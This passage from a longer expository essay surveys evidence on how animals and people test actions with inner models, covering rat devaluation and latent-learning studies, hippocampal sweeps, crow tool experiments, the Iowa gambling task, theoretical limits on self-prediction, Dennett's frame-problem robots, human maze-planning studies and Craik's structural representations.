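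This result makes Dennett's and Godfrey-Smith's views easier to reconcile. The rat assesses consequences, but it relies on how its body once reacted to the food. A feeling can be a simple substitute for a model when the rat reacts to food in front of it, and can be part of a better test when the rat connects the feeling with food that is absent.

The same rat may later stop testing the same action. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a 2021 review, distinguishes goal-directed actions, which an animal performs with the goal in memory, from habits, which it performs more automatically. Repetition can turn goal-directed actions into habits. Adams found in 1982 that rats pressed a lever less for a devalued food if they had earned 100 rewards beforehand, but not if they had earned 500.

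An animal can show both kinds of behaviour in a single session. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that had received amphetamine before training, which makes habits form sooner. After the experimenters devalued the food, these rats pressed the lever as much as before but made fewer visits to the tray where food used to arrive. Their lever pressing alone might have suggested that the food still appealed to them. Once the food returned, rats that had received no further drug pressed less, as a Skinnerian creature would after punishment.

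Devaluation experiments don't show how elaborate the test is. A rat could pass with two entries in a list, one recording that this lever produces sugar pellets and the other that sugar pellets are now disgusting. It wouldn't need to picture the lever going down. The experiments also don't show when the rat combines the two entries. It might do so when it sees the lever, or it might have lowered the stored value of pressing earlier, while resting in its cage after the illness. In the second case, the inner test would be over before the rat faced the choice.

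### Learning a maze without food

Finding food in a maze takes a chain of actions, so it might reveal a richer inner model than pressing a lever can. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that a rat in a maze learned only connections between what it sensed and how it moved. Supporters of this view compared the brain to a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing ones (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). Edward Tolman, the best-known opponent of the switchboard theory, believed that rats learned the maze's layout.

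Tolman and Charles Honzik published their most famous evidence in 1930. They let three groups of hungry rats run once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. One group always found food at the end and another never did. The third found none for ten days, then found it from day 11 onwards. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* describes how the third group did as well as the always-fed group on day 12. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, adds that it overtook that group. If rats learned only from reward, the third group should have begun to improve slowly on day 12, as the first group had at the start. Tolman called the progress that had stayed hidden until the rats found food latent learning.

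The sudden improvement shows that the rats had already learned something useful about the maze, but not that they learned it without any reward. Both unfed groups made somewhat fewer wrong turns as the days passed, and *Tell me why* treats getting out of the maze as a small reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised them for presenting the experiment as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement. He also objected to the claim that only a cognitive map could explain the result.

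For the question of inner tests, what the rats had stored matters more than whether the learning needed a reward. They might have stored a map of the whole maze, a list of which alley leads to which, or something simpler still.

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, explain latent learning with one of the simpler possibilities. In a successor representation, the animal stores how often it can expect to visit each place after taking a given action, and counts distant visits for less. It learns separately what reward each place contains. It then calculates:

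value of an action = sum over all places of (expected visits × reward there)

Suppose a rat exploring an empty maze has always reached the end box three steps after turning right at a junction. After turning left, it has always met a dead end, come back and reached the box after eleven steps. If a visit counts for 10 per cent less with each step of delay, the rat stores 0.73 visits to the box for the right turn and 0.31 for the left. When it finds food worth 5 in the box, the right turn immediately becomes worth about 3.6 and the left about 1.6. The rat can then choose correctly at the junction without imagining the route.

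If someone blocks the right-hand alley just before the box, the number stored by the shortcut, 0.73, becomes wrong and stays wrong until the rat has learned from new journeys, real or remembered. A rat that had stored which alley leads to which could change one link and work out the consequences. Tolman and Honzik changed the reward but not the maze, so their experiment can't distinguish between these two kinds of rat.

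Rats' behavior while exploring offers a better clue. In an older experiment described by Menezes and colleagues, Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze until they reached the place where food would later be put, and removed others from wherever they happened to be. Once the food was there, the first group learned faster than the second, and both learned faster than rats that hadn't explored. In simulations with 50 unrewarded trials followed by 50 rewarded ones, the successor representation produced a similar advantage, because it stores habits of movement along with the layout. A map that recorded only which places are connected should have helped both groups about equally if they had explored the maze equally well.

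But a small reward could also explain this advantage. Rats that always left the maze from the food location may have come to like going there because it meant getting out. Reward is a weaker explanation for why rats removed from anywhere in the maze also benefited, since no particular place was linked to getting out.

Sutherland and Linggard found a more revealing pattern when they tested rats in a pool with a hidden platform. At first, rats familiar with a platform in the wrong place took longer to find the right one than rats new to the pool. Once they found it, though, they soon did better than the newcomers. They seem to have had a misleading expectation about where to go, but also some knowledge of the pool that was still useful after the expectation failed.

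A map should also let a rat take a route it has never used. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and opened 18 others. The rats most often chose a path that apparently led straight towards the food. However, a lamp had been shining near the food, so they may just have headed for the light. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis from 2026, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcuts. This removes one of the most striking arguments for a maplike store in rats, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for latent learning, because a rat can benefit from exploring without being able to invent a shortcut.

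Tolman may also have meant less by "map" than the word suggests. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading Tolman's 1948 paper as an early version of later theories of inner representation badly distorts it.

### Looking down both arms

Rats sometimes pause at a junction and look one way and then the other before they choose. Tolman and other psychologists called this vicarious trial and error, a name that also suits the inner testing Dennett later described. But a rat that turns its head may only be gathering information from its eyes and whiskers. To find out whether rats also do something like trying out each path inwardly, researchers have recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps rats find their way.

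Many cells in a rat's hippocampus are most active when the rat is in one particular place. Researchers can estimate where the rat is by recording from dozens of these place cells at once. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when a rat paused at a difficult junction in a maze, its place cells sometimes briefly signalled positions down one arm and then down the other, although the rat hadn't moved.

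To test an action inwardly, an animal must evaluate the outcome it predicts. In 2009, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish found possible signs of such evaluation in a region of the rat brain called the ventral striatum. Some cells there that responded when a rat received food also became active at the junction, before the rat had chosen an arm. The rat may have been anticipating food at the end of an arm, but excitement might produce similar activity even if the rat didn't connect the food to either arm.

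The forward sweeps are very common, which makes them harder to interpret. Kenneth Kay and colleagues reported in 2020 that as rats approached a fork, the signal could switch between the two possible paths about eight times a second. In 2025, Abraham Vollan and colleagues, working with May-Britt and Edvard Moser, found that sweeps alternate between left and right even when a rat runs around an open space with no paths to choose between. Some sweeps reached places the rat had never visited and couldn't get to. The alternation continued in sleeping rats.

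These findings suggest that the rat's brain may constantly scan the space to either side, and that at a junction in a maze the scan would follow the two arms. If so, a sweep alone does not show that the rat is deliberating. It could still serve as Dennett's generator, with the tester elsewhere in the brain.

The 2025 results narrow down what rats store. A sweep into a place the rat has never visited can't be a memory of an earlier run, so the hippocampus and connected regions must be able to represent space beyond what the animal has experienced. A successor representation built only from past visits wouldn't do that without some way of generalising to new places. But a sweep through a wall contains no information about whether the rat could walk there, which an animal needs when choosing a route.

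Rats may be able to control these sweeps. A 2023 experiment by Chongxi Lai and colleagues suggests that they can at least control which places their hippocampus signals. The researchers connected hippocampal cells to a virtual reality display, so that a rat could move towards a goal, or move an object to it, by producing the activity that normally occurs when the rat is there. The rats did this and could keep the activity focused on a distant place for several seconds. However, they received a reward for doing so, and the experiment doesn't show that rats use the same ability when they choose a path on their own.

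Some evidence also suggests that model-based choice in rats depends on the hippocampus. In 2017, Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody gave rats a task with two initial choices, each of which usually led to a different one of two places where water might be available. Rats that plan should take account of whether their last choice led to the usual place, and these rats did. When the researchers temporarily silenced part of the hippocampus, this sign of planning became weaker. Because the silencing stopped everything those cells do, we can't tell whether the loss of forward sweeps caused the change.

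### Crows, two-year-olds and the untried action

The rat experiments mostly involve actions the animal has performed before. Dennett introduced the inner environment to explain how an animal could discover a good action it had never tried, and there is less evidence that animals can do this.

Godfrey-Smith uses an example in which the wind shakes a branch and fruit falls. An animal capable of classical conditioning can learn to expect fruit when the wind blows. A Skinnerian creature that happens to shake a branch can learn to do so again. A third kind of animal might see the fruit fall and realise that it could shake the branch itself. He calls such animals Pearlian creatures, after Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causes and interventions. He thinks there is a natural path from this ability to testing actions inwardly.

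In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues tested for this ability in New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, and in two-year-old children. As Godfrey-Smith describes the experiment, the crows learned to use a puzzle box that sometimes gave them food. A Pearlian creature should have been able to work out from that experience that certain new actions would also work. Children acted on this information but the crows didn't, although they readily repeated whatever had already brought them food.

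The experiment shows that skill with tools doesn't guarantee the ability to turn an observed connection into a new action. It is weaker evidence about whether crows can test actions inwardly, because the right action may never have occurred to them, or they may have considered it and wrongly rejected it. A crow that is poor at coming up with actions but excellent at testing them would behave the same way as a crow that can't test them at all.

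The result is also controversial. In 2015, Ivo Jacobs and colleagues replied that corvids, the family that includes crows, can create such interventions, citing earlier work in which crows that had learned to push down a platform with their beaks went on to drop stones on it. Taylor's group didn't accept this as conclusive. A crow that has felt the platform give way has learned from its own action, so dropping stones is closer to extending a known action than to learning from the wind.

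Crows do better when they already know the actions. In 2019, Romana Gruber, Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a problem in which they had to use one tool to get a second, then use the second to get food. The crows couldn't see one stage of the problem from another, and some of the tools or devices on offer were useless. Some birds still chose suitable sequences, so they must have remembered what was where and used that to choose their next move. This is much stronger evidence for an inner test than the puzzle box is against one, though the birds' long practice with each step may have made the sequence easier to find.

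### Feelings as filters in people

The body might warn people off bad options when they make complicated decisions, much as it may warn an animal off a bad action. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed this in the 1990s as the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily reaction, such as a faster heartbeat or a sinking feeling, that experience has attached to an option. According to Damasio, these reactions steer people away from some options before they have reasoned about them, sometimes without their noticing.

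His group tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. In two of the decks, each card wins $100, but occasional losses add up to $1,250 for every ten cards. In the other two, each card wins only $50, but the losses add up to only $250 for every ten. On average, the $100 decks therefore cost a player $25 per card, and the $50 decks earn $25. Players don't know this at the start, and keeping an exact count is difficult.

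In a 1997 experiment, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared ten healthy people with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The researchers measured sweating as a sign of bodily arousal. Healthy players began to sweat slightly when about to draw from the bad decks, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients didn't develop this reaction and kept choosing badly. Three patients worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them, while three healthy players chose well without ever working it out.

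In this task, people seem to use bodily reactions to evaluate their options. The patients who understood the decks knew the consequences but failed to act on them, as if nothing had marked those consequences as good or bad. But this interpretation depends largely on the claim that healthy players chose well before they knew why. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that players who were choosing well could usually report which decks were better. Those players could have been relying on that knowledge, with the sweating as a side effect.

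The sweating may not have been a warning either. The bad decks in the original task also involved larger sums, and people might sweat more before any large gamble. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still learned to choose the good decks, but they sweated more before drawing from them than from the bad ones.

The patients may instead have failed because they had trouble unlearning a first impression. The bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

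Perhaps the most direct test is to study people whose bodies produce few of these reactions. In 2004, H. C. Heims and colleagues did this with patients who had pure autonomic failure, a disease that damages the nerves controlling functions such as heart rate and sweating. The patients performed normally on the gambling task. Damasio can reply that the brain sometimes simulates the body's reaction instead of triggering it, through what he calls an "as-if" loop. That reply would save the hypothesis but make it much harder to refute. It would also weaken the comparison with Dennett's tribunal, because a brain that can simulate the body's reaction doesn't need the body to react.

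The gambling task therefore gives only weak support for the idea that bodily feelings filter possible actions. Its results are still compatible with a more modest role for feeling, in which a person needs some kind of evaluation, from anywhere in the brain or body, to turn a prediction into a choice. The three patients who knew which decks were bad and kept choosing them suggest this, but they are too few to settle the question.

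Dennett thinks that quick feelings also hinder people's thinking. He says some scholars dislike any hypothesis that "smacks of teleology", that is, seems to explain things by their purposes, and so they reject it without working out what would follow if it were true. He suggests that creative thinkers learn to tolerate this discomfort long enough to test the hypothesis. A rat that refuses a harmless food has the same problem as these scholars, since it will never eat enough of it to find out that it was wrong.

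## How does an agent decide what its model leaves out?

An agent that tests actions inwardly has to leave most of the world out of its model, because no brain can store everything or work everything out in time. Choosing what to omit is difficult because the agent may walk into a danger the test should have caught if it leaves out the wrong thing, but it saves no effort if it examines everything first. Experiments suggest that people often handle this by starting with very little in mind and adding an object when an imagined path runs into it.

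### Is a complete inner copy possible?

The hot-stove argument leaves open whether an inner copy could hold every fact about the world without reproducing physical properties such as heat. The simplest argument against such a copy is about size. Suppose an agent's memory consists of three on-off switches and the world around it consists of ten. The memory has 8 possible states and the world has 1,024, so each memory state has to stand for an average of 128 different worlds, which the agent can't tell apart. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make the general point that an agent that is part of the world it acts on is smaller than that world, so it can't store an accurate model of it in full detail.

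The counting argument assumes the world could be in any of its 1,024 states. If the ten switches always moved together, the world would have only two states, and a single switch of memory could record everything about it. A world with regularities like this is compressible, meaning a short description and a rule can replace a long list.

People seem to use such regularities. In *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025), participants searched for hidden exits in 21 mazes with a repeating structure, going unit by unit. The study models their knowledge as a few map fragments and a program that rebuilds the rest of the map from them. The rebuilt map is only approximate, so it still loses some detail.

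Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might, in one sense, have a complete model. It could know the true laws of physics and how the universe began, but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what the agent already knows.

The obstacle is then speed. A forecast of the weather at noon tomorrow is useless if the computer finishes it tomorrow evening, and an agent that reproduced the world step by step, using only a small part of the world's machinery, would usually fall behind. Often there is a shortcut. An astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead without working through each day in between. But such a shortcut answers one question and leaves out almost everything else. There can't be a shortcut for every question in a world that contains busy computers, because the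 results of some computations can't be found much faster than by carrying them out.

### Can a model contain its own modeller?

A complete model of the world would also have to include the agent and the model itself. A perfect map of England, laid out in England, would have to show the map, the map on the map, and so on without end. In a two-part paper from 1950, Popper argued that even in a world of classical physics, no predicting machine could fully predict its own future. He compared such a machine to Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. A machine that records its own state changes that state by recording it, so the record is always out of date.

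The regress seems unavoidable only if the machine has to describe itself piece by piece. This instruction avoids it: Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows the instruction prints the whole of it again. It doesn't need to contain an endless series of copies, because it uses the same text both as an order and as material to print.

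The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this trick is very general. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates his theorem as the claim that, for any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. For example, if f turns each program into one that prints the original's text, then e prints its own text.

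In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), Wolpert uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can contain a computer that simulates that whole universe, including the computer. This contradicts *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), which argues that simulating a universe from within is impossible because the simulated inhabitants would run simulations of their own, and the outermost computer would have to supply the resources for all of them. But Wolpert's proof assumes that the universe is deterministic and computable, that everything outside the computer is finite, and that the computer's memory can grow without limit, which no animal's memory can do.

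The theorem also doesn't show that the computer can finish its prediction in time. If it finished early and stopped, its memory would still hold the prediction at the predicted moment. The full prediction would then have to include that entire memory as well as everything outside the computer, which is impossible because no text can contain all of itself and something more. Like Tristram Shandy, a computer of this kind can therefore describe the whole universe only as it was at some earlier moment.

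Popper was also interested in predictions that change what they predict, which he called the Oedipus effect. Such predictions can still be correct. Suppose an app forecasts how many people will eat at a restaurant tonight, and some people avoid crowds, so the number who come is 90 minus half the forecast. If the app forecasts 60, then 90 minus 30, or 60, people come. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticizes earlier writers for overlooking this possibility and notes that engineers who design control systems routinely deal with it.

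But suppose the app can only forecast "busy" or "quiet", and everyone stays away if it forecasts "busy" and comes if it forecasts "quiet". Neither forecast can be right. Wolpert shows that every predictor faces at least one question like this. He defines an inference device by two features of each possible history of the universe. One is the device's setup, which covers its programming and the question it is asked. The other is its conclusion, yes or no. The device infers a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right conclusion in every history where the device has that setup.

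No setup lets the device correctly answer whether its own conclusion will be "no". If it concludes "yes", the right answer was "no", and if it concludes "no", the right answer was "yes". The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics or the device's computing power, and the device fails even if its programmer has already stored the correct answer in it. Wolpert also proves that two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions, provided that the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other.

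Wolpert's result rules out a predictor that is right about everything. Dennett's Popperian creatures need much less than that, so an animal loses very little by this limit. Wolpert also proves that for any given fact there could be a device that infers it. A device that can't predict its own next answer may still be perfectly reliable about everyday things such as stoves.

The limit matters more when agents try to outguess each other. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the future route of a road while the builders, who can see the map, are determined to prove it wrong. Rock-paper-scissors players have a similar problem, which they can solve only by choosing at random. Theorists have extended this solution to agents that learn about one another, but only by giving the agents unlimited processing power.

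An agent can also be unable to consider the true hypothesis about its world. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment it might be in, but is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI's world contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among the possibilities it considers. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent in this position can predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may swing back and forth forever and it may misidentify what causes what. Misidentifying causes is a particular problem for an agent that tests actions inwardly, because it wants to know what an action would cause.

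### Three robots and a bomb

Small size and lack of time force an agent to leave things out of its model. Dennett's 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels* uses a story about three robots to explain why it is so hard to leave out the right things.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

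Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

The designers teach their third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

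R1 is a Popperian creature with a bad filter. It tested its action inwardly but left out the one fact that mattered. R1D1 and R2D1 had better information but did no better, because they spent their time on facts that didn't matter. An agent with an inner test can therefore still die along with its hypotheses. All three robots had the information they needed, but they couldn't call on the right piece of it in time.

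Researchers call this the frame problem, but they use the name for two different problems. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined it for a narrow problem in logic. A robot that plans by logical deduction needs rules for what each action changes and what it doesn't. For example, it needs a rule that a blue box is still blue after the robot moves it. With 10 kinds of action and 50 properties, the robot could need 500 rules, most of them for properties that the action doesn't change. A single rule that blue things stay blue wouldn't work, because somebody might paint them.

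One early remedy was to assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. Dennett objects that this brings back R1's mistake. If the definition of carrying a plate mentions only the plate, an agent that carries his turkey sandwich to the table on a plate will conclude that the sandwich is still in the kitchen. Logicians later found compact ways to state what an action leaves unchanged, and these largely solve the narrow problem.

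Dennett cares more about the broad problem of how any agent finds the relevant part of what it knows quickly enough to use it. He distinguishes this from the old problem of how to learn from experience. Suppose R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its action. It would know that the wheels will squeak with probability 0.7864, that no live elephants will be in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. The fact about the bomb could save the robot, but the robot would still have to find that fact among all the others. Storage is part of the difficulty, but Dennett thinks time is the larger part. He writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless its design brings up the right facts at the right moment.

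### Replies to the frame problem

Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving machines stereotyped situations, which they called frames and scripts. A machine with a script for restaurants would expect a menu and a bill, and wouldn't consider whether the ceiling might change colour. Dennett grants that this works well while the world fits the stereotypes. When it doesn't, the machine behaves like an insect stuck in a routine, and a human designer has to add the missing case. People also rely on stereotypes, but they make their own and usually have some deeper understanding to use when one fails.

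Others tried to change the logic. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. McCarthy's example is a puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river in a rowing boat. Most people assume that there is no bridge and that the boat doesn't leak, although the puzzle mentions neither, and they would drop these assumptions if told otherwise. McCarthy and others developed logics that let a machine make such assumptions and withdraw them later.

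Dennett doubts that such logics describe what brains do. He suspects they are "cognitive wheels", clever pieces of engineering that are profoundly unlike anything biological, as wheels are unlike legs. This wouldn't matter to an engineer who only wanted a robot to survive. Even if Dennett is right, the logics might still describe the task correctly, and he takes that defence of them seriously.

Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars later offered a more biological answer, discussed in the Conscious Entities blog post *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010). On their view, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel. Each responds when something relevant to it comes up, so no central process has to search everything the brain knows. This would save R2D1 a lot of time. But each process still needs a way to recognise what is relevant to it, and a process that watches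 for bombs helps only if it responds to "the wagon is moving" as well as to "there is a bomb".

According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that the problem arises partly because researchers assume, wrongly in his view, that intelligent behaviour depends on inner representations. An agent that just responds to its situation has no store of facts to search. Skilled habits may well work this way, but nothing in R1's immediate situation would have made it avoid the danger it faced.

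### How people simplify a maze

People do ignore most things without any apparent effort, so psychologists can study which things they ignore. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a paper that *Nature* published in 2022, propose that people choose a simplified version of a problem before, or while, they plan. They call the simplified version a construal, and they score it by this rule:

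value of a construal = usefulness of the resulting plan − number of causes and effects it includes

The usefulness of a simplified model depends on how well plans made with it work in the real world. If someone plans how to drag a coffee table across a living room but leaves the couch out of her model, the plan may seem perfect and still make her back into the couch.

Suppose a maze contains three obstacles. A blocks the direct route to the goal. The way around A on the right looks shorter than the way around on the left, but C blocks it. B stands in a far corner. The walker loses one point for each step it takes and one for each obstacle it keeps in mind.

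| Obstacles in mind | What the walker does | Steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs into A, then into C, then goes left | 30 | −30 |
| A | Goes right, runs into C, then goes left | 22 | −23 |
| A and C | Goes left at once | 14 | −16 |
| A, B and C | Goes left at once | 14 | −17 |

The best construal contains A and C. The walker never goes near C, but she has to know about it to see that the left-hand route is better. B is just as real, but keeping it in mind takes effort and doesn't improve her route.

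Ho and colleagues tested whether people simplify in this way by having them steer a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and, in the first experiment, seven obstacles that differed from maze to maze. After each of 12 mazes, 161 participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to give higher ratings to the obstacles they should have kept in mind under the rule. The result held for another 162 people who had to plan ahead because the obstacles disappeared once they began to move.

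Awareness ratings are rather weak evidence, since people may just notice whatever they pass. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path a person took predicted the ratings better than the rule did. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes with obstacles like C, which matter to the choice of route but lie far from the best one. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was real. Here the rule predicted accuracy much better than distance from the path did.

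Ho and colleagues also ran two control experiments. In one, people looked at the same mazes for as long as the original participants had, but only waited for a red dot to appear. In the other, people followed a trail of crumbs along an original participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The rule still helped explain what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for what people remembered in both control experiments.

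In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the obstacles stayed hidden until a participant moved the mouse over them. This showed what people looked at while they were still planning, and again they tended to look at the obstacles the rule picked out. Across all the planning experiments, which had 825 participants, the rule improved on ten rival explanations combined for every measure of attention or memory.

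*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses the same idea in reverse, inferring from what someone does what they must have left out. If a driver steers as though a parked car weren't there, the method infers that the driver was paying it no attention. This inference depends on the assumption that people plan sensibly with whatever they have in mind, because a clumsy driver may steer badly round a car that she has seen.

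### Adding things when they get in the way

The rule defines the best construal but doesn't include a method for finding it. To calculate their predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer plan a route for each of the 128 possible sets of the maze's seven obstacles, then test each route in the full maze. They say they don't suppose people do this, and it would be absurd if people did, because someone who planned 128 routes to find out which obstacles to ignore would be behaving like R2D1.

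Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, put the difficulty more generally. To know exactly how much worse a simplification makes a plan, a planner has to compare it with the full version, and by then it would have been easier to use the full version from the start. They propose that people build a simplified model as they plan, rather than choosing one in advance. A planner begins with only the goal, the thing that moves and whatever is the same every time. She imagines one step and looks at where it would take her. If something is in the way, she adds it to her model and plans again. Things she hasn't needed for a while gradually drop out of memory.

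In the maze with obstacles A, B and C, she would imagine going straight ahead and notice A. If she then imagined going right, she would notice C and try the left. She would never think about B, and she wouldn't have to decide not to. If she happened to try the left first, it wouldn't matter that she missed C as well.

Chen and colleagues compared the two accounts using the data from the original maze experiments. The accounts were about equally good at predicting what people remembered. In the memory test the researchers examined most closely, the correlations were 0.95 for the step-by-step account and 0.93 for the older one. The step-by-step account was clearly better at predicting which hidden obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in the two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older account.

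A different task separated the accounts more sharply. People looked at a picture of a ball above an array of obstacles, predicted which of five buckets it would fall into, and then had to recall where certain obstacles were. Some obstacles lay in the ball's path but made no difference to which bucket it landed in. Others would have made a large difference, but the ball had only about an even chance of hitting them. People remembered the first kind better, as the step-by-step account predicts, while the older account predicts better memory for the second kind. The step-by-step account's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memory, and the older account's had a correlation of −0.65.

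People's models in these tasks therefore seem to contain what their imagined path touches, whether or not it affects the answer. This is slightly wasteful, but it may take much less effort than finding out which things affect the answer. In simulations on 40 random mazes, Chen and colleagues varied how heavily they penalized computation and memory, and the step-by-step method was the most efficient under most of the penalties they tried. A planner that included every obstacle did better when computation was penalized heavily and memory lightly, because replanning takes computation.

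This is not enough to claim that the frame problem is solved. The mazes stay still, everything in them is visible or can be revealed by moving the mouse, and an obstacle matters only if something bumps into it. Chen and colleagues accept that most real scenes are more complicated, and that people need other kinds of knowledge to decide where to begin. The experimenters had also decided in advance what could be relevant, so participants did not have to work out whether, for example, an obstacle's colour mattered.

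R1 might have failed even with this method. If it had imagined the wagon rolling towards the door and checked only for obstacles, it would have found a clear path, because the bomb was on the wagon. To notice the bomb, it would also have had to check for things that move with the wagon. People know to do this because they have moved things before.

Dennett thinks people's plans are sloppier than they seem. Someone who has carefully worked out how to get a piano upstairs may still find halfway up that it won't go round the corner. Dennett suggests that people manage because they remember stories about other people's mistakes and check their progress often. Checking is a good substitute for a fuller model when the mover can put the piano down and think again, but it wouldn't have helped R1, which had no second chance.

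## Must an inner model share the structure of what it represents?

An animal can choose well with an inner model that shares very little structure with the world. Shared structure mainly saves memory and makes the model easier to correct when the world changes. Many philosophers make the stronger claim that an inner state is a model of something only if the relations among its parts match those among the thing's parts. They call such a state a structural representation, and their usual example is a map. This claim is hard to assess because it depends on how strictly "the same structure" is defined. Under a very loose definition, four spoons in a drawer have the structure of a railway, while under a very strict one, even a book of instructions for pilots lacks the structure of flying.

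### Craik's working models

Kenneth Craik's small-scale model of reality is an early version of this view. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) divides predictive thought into three steps. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold a train translates the bridge into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into something she can build or observe. She learns much the same as she would by building the bridge and sending a train across it, but Craik points out that her mind doesn't contain a material bridge.

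For Craik, a model is any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He means that it works in the same way as the process, in whatever respects matter at the time. It doesn't have to look the same. His example is a machine for predicting tides that Lord Kelvin, a Victorian physicist, designed from pulleys and levers. Each pulley moves up and down in time with one influence on the tide, and a cord that runs over all the pulleys adds up their movements. With only two pulleys, for the main effects of the moon and the sun, the machine would calculate:

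height above average = M × cos(360° × t/12.42) + S × cos(360° × t/12)

Here t is the time in hours, and M and S are the sizes of the two effects. If M is 2 metres and S is 1 metre, high tide is 3 metres above average when the effects coincide. The moon's rhythm is slightly slower than the sun's, so about a week later they work against each other, and high tide is only 1 metre above average. The machine's movements combine in the same way as the influences on the tide, although it contains no water or moon.

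Predicting real tides takes more pulleys. According to the blog post *Predicting the tides based on purposefully false models*, a machine that went into use in the United States in 1914 had 15,000 pieces and accounted for 37 components of the tide. Some of these components have no cause of their own. For instance, the moon's distance from the earth varies, and the mathematicians behind these machines treated the variation as the effect of extra, imaginary moons that circled the earth at steady speeds.

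The machine therefore shares more structure with the record of the tide than with the sea and sky that produce the tide. A harbourmaster couldn't use it to find out how a new sea wall would change the tides. She would have to build the wall and take new measurements. Craik's definition covers both models that match only what they predict and models that also match its causes. The difference is important for an animal that wants to know what its own actions would cause.

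Craik suggested that the brain contains models in this sense, in which interactions between active nerve cells stand for causes and effects outside it. He also expected every model to fail somewhere, because it will have some properties its object lacks.

### When two things have the same structure

Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a more exact definition. Take some inner items, such as cells or marks, and a relation V that holds between some of them. Take some things in the world and a relation H that holds between some of those. A structural correspondence exists if a rule f pairs each inner item with a thing in the world so that, for any two items v₁ and v₂:

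V(v₁, v₂) holds if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds

Suppose a railway has four stations in a row, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dale. Someone draws a map with a labelled dot for each station and a line between two dots whenever a track runs directly between their stations. Here V is "has a line to", H is "has a direct track to", and f takes each dot to the station with that name. Of the six pairs of dots, three have both a line and a track and three have neither, so the map passes the test for all six.

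A map can also share only part of the network's structure. If a printer adds a line from Ash to Dale by mistake, five of the six pairs of stations still match. A traveller who counts stages on the map will be right about five of the six journeys, but she will expect Ash to Dale to take one stage instead of three. If the printer instead swaps the names Birch and Cedar, only two pairs match, and she will be right about only two journeys.

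The swapped map shows four dots in a row, like the correct one, and without the names nobody could tell the two maps apart. The right shape therefore doesn't help a traveller unless each dot also stands for the right station.

### How likeness could explain success

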